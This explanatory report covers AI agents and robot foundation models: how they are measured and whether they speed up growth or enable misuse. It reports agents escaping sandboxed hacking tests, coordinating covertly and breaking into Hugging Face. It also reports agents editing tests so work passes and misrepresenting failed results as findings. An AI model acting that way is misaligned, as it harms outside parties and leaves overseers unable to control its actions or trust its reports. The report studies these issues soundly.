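# AI agents that operate computers and robots and do research: faster growth and science versus the risk of misuse

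## What these agents are and why they raise both hopes and fears

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a laboratory robot, gets the result, and continues until the task is done. People use agents to write software, analyse data and carry out parts of scientific research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. An agent that can do a week of skilled work in a day could speed up science and economic growth considerably, but it could also help someone break into a hospital's computers faster.

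### Models, agents and the controls around them

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths, called weights or parameters, come from training on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent also needs software called scaffolding, which lets the model plan ahead, use tools and act on the results.

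Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks an agent to find the members who have not paid this year's fee and draft a reminder to each. The model writes a short plan. The software around it opens the bank statement and passes the contents to the model, which compares the names with the membership list and finds fourteen missing. The agent then searches old emails, a step that was not in its plan, and learns that two of the fourteen paid from a partner's account. It drafts twelve reminders and asks the treasurer whether to send them. The system counts as an agent because it uses each result to decide the next step, without anyone typing instructions in between.

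The strongest agents of late 2026 take on far longer jobs. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (further agents that each do part of the job). According to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that an agent finishes at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in tests before the model's release, it also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

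Who can use such a model depends first on whether its developer publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot take back published weights or monitor what people do with them.

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, which are measures in a model, or in the service that runs it, that stop or detect harmful use. For example, a filter might block requests for help with weapons. Developers also use access controls, which are rules about who may use which model or ability and what proof of identity or purpose they must provide. Anthropic uses both with Fable 5.2. The service passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity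 to weaker models, but security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described most of this idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and guessed that it would become real in 1978. He imagined that people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant progress far faster than any before. He also imagined robots with simple bodies that would take orders from people while their "brains" sat in the main machines, and he expected these robots to put many people out of work.

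Three years later Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought human survival depended on building one early. But in the 1962 essay he worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one, under the control of the United Nations.

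In 2021 the writer Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, described AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many that together cover the work. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". This is a lower bar than Good's machine, which had to beat everyone at everything, and Karnofsky thought PASTA could change the world without being general intelligence. He reasoned that computers already help with innovation, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. If software could do those steps too, there could be as many copies of it as the available computers can run.

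*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such an AI works with what a remote employee has (text, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet) and takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026.

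Amodei sells the technology he describes, and he concedes in the same essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits. The definition is still a useful yardstick. The agents of late 2026 have the interfaces it calls for and can keep working for days. But they fail more than half of a set of freelance projects, so they are not more skilled than the best humans at every kind of remote work.

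### Why agents could speed up growth

Put as premises, the hopeful argument runs like this:

1. Once an agent can do a skilled job, its owner can run many copies of it, each faster than a person.
2. The supply of skilled workers, and of researchers above all, limits how fast technology and the economy grow.
3. Agents can do nearly every task in that work, so few steps still wait for a person.
4. Therefore growth speeds up, and some of the new ideas and wealth go into more and better agents, which speeds it up further.

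The least disputed point is that agents can be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that agents reach expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as they do today, so an agent's cost per finished task is the evidence to watch.

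Labour limits growth, which Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, illustrates with laptops. A billion excellent laptops would raise the output of the world's workers, but once they had ten billion, another billion would add very little because nobody would be left to use them. If AI systems could do any work that a person does with a laptop, that limit might be much higher. Davidson thinks it plausible that growth could then reach 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, though the predictions of growth models depend heavily on how much of the work agents can do.

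A good reply, much of it from Amodei himself, is that some work is limited by things other than labour. Cells divide at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence does not remove these limits, at least not quickly, though Amodei expects it to find ways round many of them over time, for instance through laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. So the premise is probably true of software and mathematics, and only partly true of medicine. Records of how long agent-led projects take in each field, and what delays them, would settle the question.

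The case for faster growth depends most on the claim that agents can do nearly every task, which also looks like its weakest claim. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains why with the idea of a weak link, a necessary task that holds back total output when it improves more slowly than the others. He points out that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks automation could raise growth above the roughly 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but he expects the large gains only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

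The evidence on this is mixed so far. It includes the length of task that agents can finish, the share of paid work they do to a professional standard, and the laboratory steps that still need human hands. Chan and colleagues note that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. They also note that these systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that good benchmark scores do not always lead to real productivity.

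### Why the same skills could help people do harm

The fearful argument starts from the same scarcity of skilled labour:

1. A very destructive project takes ability as well as motive, and the skill and labour it needs keep that ability rare.
2. Agents supply skill and labour to whoever runs them.
3. Some people with the motive will get to use capable agents, despite safeguards and access controls.
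4. Therefore more destructive projects succeed, unless defences improve at least as fast.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Amodei, suggests that people with the ability to cause mass harm may even be less likely to have the motive. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly trained, with a steady career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which obtained the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it in Tokyo in 1995. But neither the cult nor the other skilled attackers Amodei lists used a contagious pathogen, and he thinks this is because they were unable to make or get one. An AI agent that could guide an untrained person through every step would remove that protection. The historical record fits this account, but it consists of a handful of cases, and nobody can say how many would-be attackers gave up for lack of skill rather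 than for other reasons.

Experiments can test whether agents really supply the missing skill. In computing they already do. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have taken place on a large scale, some of them espionage by states. The evidence in biology is less direct. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, but those figures come from tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have since released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. These precautions do not show that the models' help is enough for a novice to succeed.

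Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely heard, concerns who would use an agent this way. The people who would gain most from its help are unskilled and often disturbed, and most lack the patience for a project that takes months. A biological attack may also infect the attacker. He replies that the motive has to appear only once, and that organised terrorists do put in the time. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument from lone amateurs to organised groups. These groups tend to have some skill and labour already, so an agent probably adds less to what they can do than it would for an amateur.

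Better defences could still offset the added risk of misuse. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack more easily in computing, where AI can speed up both. In biology, AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time.

Jones adds a reason why the harm might come before the benefit. Weak links slow the gains, because output rises sharply only when agents can do nearly all the tasks in a chain. Someone who wants to damage the chain needs to break just one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. This argument is strong for attacks that happen entirely on computers but weaker for other attacks, which have weak links too, since somebody must still get the materials, do the bench work and avoid arrest.

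Doubts about whether agents are reliable enough for serious work therefore weaken both the argument for faster growth and the argument about misuse, but they weaken the growth argument more. Faster growth across the whole economy requires agents that can do almost everything, whereas someone planning a single attack needs agents only for the few things the planner can't do.

### Misuse and loss of control

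Misuse is different from loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them. Amodei uses his country of geniuses to separate the two. If the country has hostile aims of its own, the danger is loss of control. If it obeys like a country of mercenaries, the danger is misuse by whoever hires it, such as a terrorist or a government that wants to seize more power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates them, classing loss of control as a malfunction rather than as malicious use. An incident in 2026 shows how similar the two can look from outside. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging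 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Hugging Face suffered the same harm as the victim of any other cyberattack, but this was not misuse, because no person had intended it. A filter that turns away malicious customers would not have helped, because no customer had asked for the break-in.

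## How an agent carries out a long task on a computer

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a theatre manager asks an agent to find out why the booking website sometimes sells the same seat to two people, and to fix the problem. The scaffolding first assembles a text for the model to read, which contains the manager's instruction, a list of the tools the agent may use, and the rules for using them. The model stores nothing between steps, so anything it needs has to be in this text.

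The model replies with a plan, perhaps to read the code that assigns seats, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. Then it chooses one action. It can type a command to open a file or run a program. It can also work through the screen, in which case the scaffolding sends it a picture of the screen and the model answers with the spot to click or the words to type. Or it can call another program directly with a request in a fixed format, for instance to get a list of double bookings from the database. Direct calls are much quicker than clicking, but a lot of software offers only a screen made for people. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

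The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads again before it chooses the next action. Suppose the database returns forty double bookings, each with two customers who paid within a second of each other. The agent had planned to look for a mistake in the seating plan, but now it examines what happens when two payments arrive at once instead. Older agents were bad at this kind of correction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports, based on transcripts of failed runs, that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

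The loop ends when the model sends a final answer instead of another action, or when it reaches a limit on time or text. For the theatre, the agent can write a small test in which two invented customers buy the same seat at the same moment, and stop once only one of them gets it. Many jobs have no such test, and an agent may then stop too early and report success. Even with a test, it may cheat by changing the test instead of the booking code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, watches for such cheating in its own experiments. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

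### Notes, memory and teams

The text grows with every step, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. An agent that works for days would run out of room, so it has to keep notes. The scaffolding may prompt the model to replace the older part of the text with a summary. The agent can also keep a file of what it has tried and what remains to be done, and reread it later. Both methods lose detail. If the summary omits the manager's instruction not to change the payment system, the agent may change it.

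Long texts can make a model less accurate even when they fit in its context window. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two openly available models a series of small steps, and then a version with twice as many. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate in the longer version on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to consult. The exercises were artificial, but they suggest that an agent should keep its working text short.

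A team of agents can also share a long task. A lead agent divides the job and gives each subagent its own instructions and tools. Each subagent runs its own loop and sends back a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to read all of the subagents' work. The subagents can also work at the same time.

How much a team of agents helps depends on how easily the job can be divided. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand agents could finish them in about the time one agent needs for one problem. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand agents would save far less time on the debugging, because most of them would be waiting for another agent's result.

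### How METR measures the length of a task

METR describes an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours.

The measurement starts with the people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots its success rate against the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of task length takes up the same space on the chart, and fits a logistic curve,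 which is S-shaped. The curve can be written as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $H$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance, $(t/H)^{\beta}$ has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $H \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

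In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, the original GPT-4 has a horizon of about three and a half minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and twenty minutes. From 2023 onwards, the horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days, faster than the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found for 2019 to early 2025.

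The estimates are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those, so the other times are estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

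The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another. At one doubling every 131 days, an error of that size equals about five months of progress.

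But equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and then it climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

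### The November 2026 update and the judgment gap

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

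The same models did worse where the work needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Training probably explains much of this. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a quick, reliable way to recognise success. A program often passes or fails its tests within seconds, but whether a research direction was a good choice may stay unclear for months. Late or ambiguous results also make it harder for an agent to correct itself as it works. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where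 feedback was unclear or the agent had to find information that nobody had given it. AI research also involves choosing what to study, so the gap affects how far AI can keep speeding up its own development, as a separate METR study suggests it already does at Anthropic.

### From half the time to nearly always

Most people who hand over a job want better odds than a coin toss. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out how far an agent can be trusted with shorter tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. If the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work, success declines like a radioactive substance:

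$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

The 50% horizon $H$ is then the agent's half-life. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = H \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32H$, and setting it to 0.99 gives about $0.0145H$. An agent with a horizon of one 40-hour week would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 13 hours and a 99% chance of completing one of about 35 minutes.

METR's measurements do not fit this well. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. (The larger set of tasks later raised the first figure to about three and a half hours.) Ord's model predicts 44 minutes where METR found 25. In METR's own formula, the two measurements imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which gives these chances of success:

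| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

So GPT-5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than it would have with a constant failure rate. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Under Ord's model, they would be about three times shorter.

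One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has got past the difficult beginning has understood the problem. Ord came round to this view in 2026, writing, as quoted by Zhao, that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". But Zhao proves that the curve cannot show whether this explanation is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. For example, an agent might have a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and thirty minutes on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but across all the tasks its 50% horizon is about an hour and a half and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.22, compared with 0.32 for an agent with the same constant failure rate on every task.

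Repeated attempts at the same task show that an agent's overall success rate partly reflects a mixture of tasks it does reliably and tasks it consistently fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure therefore helps with some tasks but wastes money on others. Someone who knows from experience which jobs suit the agent can trust it with much longer jobs than its 80% horizon suggests.

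### Tests on real work

METR's tasks are mostly exercises in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later, and Anthropic reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

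Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average, but Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The requirements the models missed may also be the hard ones, so the models may be less than two thirds of the way to automating the work.

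Somebody still has to check the agent's work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it. In a milder failure, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much information into a chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from.

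Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including those two, and that none met the standard for an employee. However, Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Scores on a test that drops tasks as agents master them understate how much of the original work agents can now do.

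### Why the measures disagree

GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a week, delivers about one freelance project in five to a professional standard, and met Epoch's full standard on none of Epoch's tasks. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The one-week figure is a 50% horizon, which means the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. A client or an employer wants the whole job done properly, and one serious flaw can make otherwise good work unacceptable.

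The scoring differs too. METR's main tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR says agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead. A program may pass all its automatic tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

Background knowledge also matters. The people METR timed knew little or nothing about the project behind each task, like a new employee or a freelancer. Epoch's staff, by contrast, know what their organisation has published, what its readers expect and which mistakes it made last year. An agent has to learn this from documents, but some of it was never written down.

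Agents have not improved equally in all the fields the tests cover. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way for other kinds of work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the problem is bad enough to discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimated the models' 80% horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks, and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's findings from their internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. "Wrong"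 also seems too strong for the chart, because METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. But the criticism is fair when people take a one-week horizon to mean a week of an employee's work.

The share of real work that a client or employer would accept is therefore the better guide to economic growth, and it is lower than the time horizons would imply. The horizons may be a better guide to misuse, at least on computers. An attempt to break into a system usually either works or fails, and the attacker finds out quickly, so it is more like METR's exercises than a day's work at Epoch.

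## How robots are given general skills

For decades, an expert had to program a robot's movements for each new job, which often took months. A robot foundation model replaces most of that programming with learning. It is a single neural network, trained on data from many tasks and robots, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Computer agents produce text, clicks and code, so they need such a model, or a person, to fold a shirt or load a machine.

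### From camera images to movements

The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced its model π0.7 in April 2026, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how it works. Take a two-armed kitchen robot that gets the instruction to peel some carrots:

1. Up to four cameras supply images from the front, the wrists and sometimes the rear. The model also gets images from the past few seconds and the current position of each joint.
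2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, relates the instruction to the pictures. It has to work out, for instance, which object on the counter is the peeler.
3. A smaller network, the action module, produces a burst of 50 movement commands. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so a burst covers one second.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then switches to a new burst based on fresh images.

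Physical Intelligence's model revises the robot's movements two or three times a second. If a peeler slips, the robot can reach for it in the next burst of movement. The robot keeps moving while the model computes, so the company trained the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which helps each burst join smoothly onto the last.

There are usually several good ways to make a movement. A robot can pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim, but the average of the two may miss both. Action modules commonly avoid this with a method called flow matching. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a study from the Toyota Research Institute, write it as a mixture of a recorded burst $A$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

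$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). During training, the network gets the mixture and learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts (five for π0.7). Different starting noise can lead to different movements, such as one towards the handle and another towards the rim.

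### How an agent could direct a robot

Peeling carrots takes minutes, but each burst of movement lasts a second, so π0.7 relies on another model to break the task into short instructions such as "pick up the peeler". An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which shows details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a handle.

A general computer agent could do the second model's job, using the robot model as one of its tools. The agent would send an instruction such as "open the air fryer", get a camera image back and choose the next instruction, without any knowledge of joints or motors. It could also be fairly slow, because the robot model handles everything that needs a quick reaction.

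An experiment with an air fryer suggests that this division of labour can work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account on the company's website, describes a robot that was told only to load a sweet potato. It got part of the way after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the instruction-giving model on what the person had said, and the robot did about as well without the person's help. For this task, then, much of what the robot lacked was a plan in words, which agents can supply. But the robot model must also be able to carry out each instruction, and Physical Intelligence's earlier models did very poorly with the same coaching.

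### Why training data are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but there is no comparable archive of hand movements and grips. Lin and colleagues estimate that the available robot data is orders of magnitude smaller than the text and image data used to train vision-language models.

The most direct way to collect more training data is for a person to steer a robot through a task while it records the images and movements. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that this is slow, expensive and tied to the hardware, and that the recordings tend to cover the same few tasks and places. Their employer, the electronics company Xiaomi, therefore mostly recorded people using handheld grippers, for more than 100,000 hours, in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. It used about 10,000 more hours of recordings, most of them from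 real robots, to teach its model to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the company Generalist trained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices, and used no robot data until the model had to learn a particular job.

Robots' own attempts are another source of training data, but many of them are failures, and a model that imitates every attempt will imitate those too. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, then prompts the trained model for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by training models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as worse recordings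 were added, while models trained without them could get worse.

More training data helps, though each extra hour helps less. Guo and colleagues trained versions of their model on different amounts of gripper recordings, from none to 20,000 hours. They then gave every version the same robot training and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar places. The success rate was 26% with no recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with all 20,000. The last 10,000 hours accounted for 6 percentage points of the gain.

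Training on data from other sources mainly makes a model more adaptable. Lin and colleagues compared 89 models in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Images with text and recordings from other kinds of robot improved results on new tasks and in changed surroundings, but made no significant difference on tasks the models had already been trained on.

### Success rates and test conditions

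Generalist followed GEN-1 in August 2026 with GEN-1.5, which it describes in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. GEN-1 has a very high success rate and GEN-1.5 has more modest ones, while scores are very low on RoboDojo, a benchmark that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, built to test a wide range of robot skills. The conditions differ a great deal:

| Model | Tasks | Preparation | Success rate |
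|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Selected repetitive tasks | About an hour of robot data per task | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short, simple tasks | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same ten tasks | Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task | 83% |
| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | None | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | None | 60–80% |
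| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Four hard new tasks | Under ten hours of data per task on average | 75% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks | 100 demonstrations each for 34 tasks, none for 8 | 14% |

Generalist's GEN-1 model folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. The company concedes that some jobs need a success rate above 99%. The model packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds. At that speed, a robot that worked without a break and failed once in a hundred tries would fail about every 26 minutes, so somebody would have to be nearby.

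GEN-1.5 lets a robot attempt a task without further training. A user puts a recording of the task, such as unzipping a pencil pouch, into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot tries it straight away. The 59% success rate is too low for most purposes, but a little training can improve it.

π0.7 does longer household jobs, such as making espresso or replacing a bin bag, and can transfer skills between robots. Physical Intelligence had collected shirt-folding data mostly on small, light arms, and never on the pair of large industrial arms it used for the test. The model folded shirts with the large arms 80% of the time, using a different grip that suited them better. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, managed 80.6%. How new π0.7's other "new" tasks are is harder to say. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing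 an air fryer in the training data.

Xiaomi tested its model on packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing boxes. The model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence. Each model had only ten attempts per task, so Xiaomi's 75% could easily be off by ten points.

### How 99% and 20 can both be true

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 20.07 out of 100 on RoboDojo, compared with the previous best of 13.07. The score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the model completed 14% of its attempts. Experts who steered the simulated robot by hand scored 80.42 and completed 76% of their attempts.

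The choice of tasks explains part of the gap with GEN-1's 99%. Generalist selected repetitive jobs, while Chen and colleagues chose tasks to expose different weaknesses. In one, an object disappears on a conveyor belt and the robot must later pick out a matching one. In another, the robot must push tubes into narrow holes.

The amount of practice explains less than one might expect. RoboDojo supplies about 35 minutes of demonstrations for a typical task, compared with an hour for Generalist. But eight of RoboDojo's tasks have no demonstrations, because they test whether a model can apply old skills to new instructions, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 3.94 on those.

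Robots can do much worse when their surroundings change. On 12 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the attempts in a familiar scene and half with new backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter. The best model in their paper, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 21.98 in the familiar scene and 1.57 in the changed ones. A factory can keep its lighting and the position of its parts the same all day, so GEN-1's result is more useful to a factory owner. RoboDojo is probably a better guide to how a robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

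Chen and colleagues also set 18 tasks for real robots, and the best of ten models succeeded in only 12.8% of its attempts, so simulation does not explain the low scores. Human operators succeeded every time with the same robots, so the failures came from the models rather than the arms and grippers. GEN-1 was not tested and might have done better.

### How many robots there are

Market researchers count humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a person, more closely than other general-purpose robots. These counts are an imperfect measure of general-purpose robots as a whole, because many robot foundation models run on arms fixed to a table or a wheeled base.

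Counts of humanoid robot shipments also disagree. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a still higher figure from another Chinese industry body. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC, 432% more than a year earlier.

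IDC's growth rate implies that makers shipped about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025. Shipments grew by a factor of 5.32 in twelve months, so they doubled every

$$\frac{12}{\log_2 5.32} \approx 5 \text{ months}$$

Counterpoint's figures give a doubling time of about six months for humanoid robot shipments, but growth may have slowed since then. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter. The previous two quarters averaged about 11,000, which makes the recent doubling time roughly eight months.

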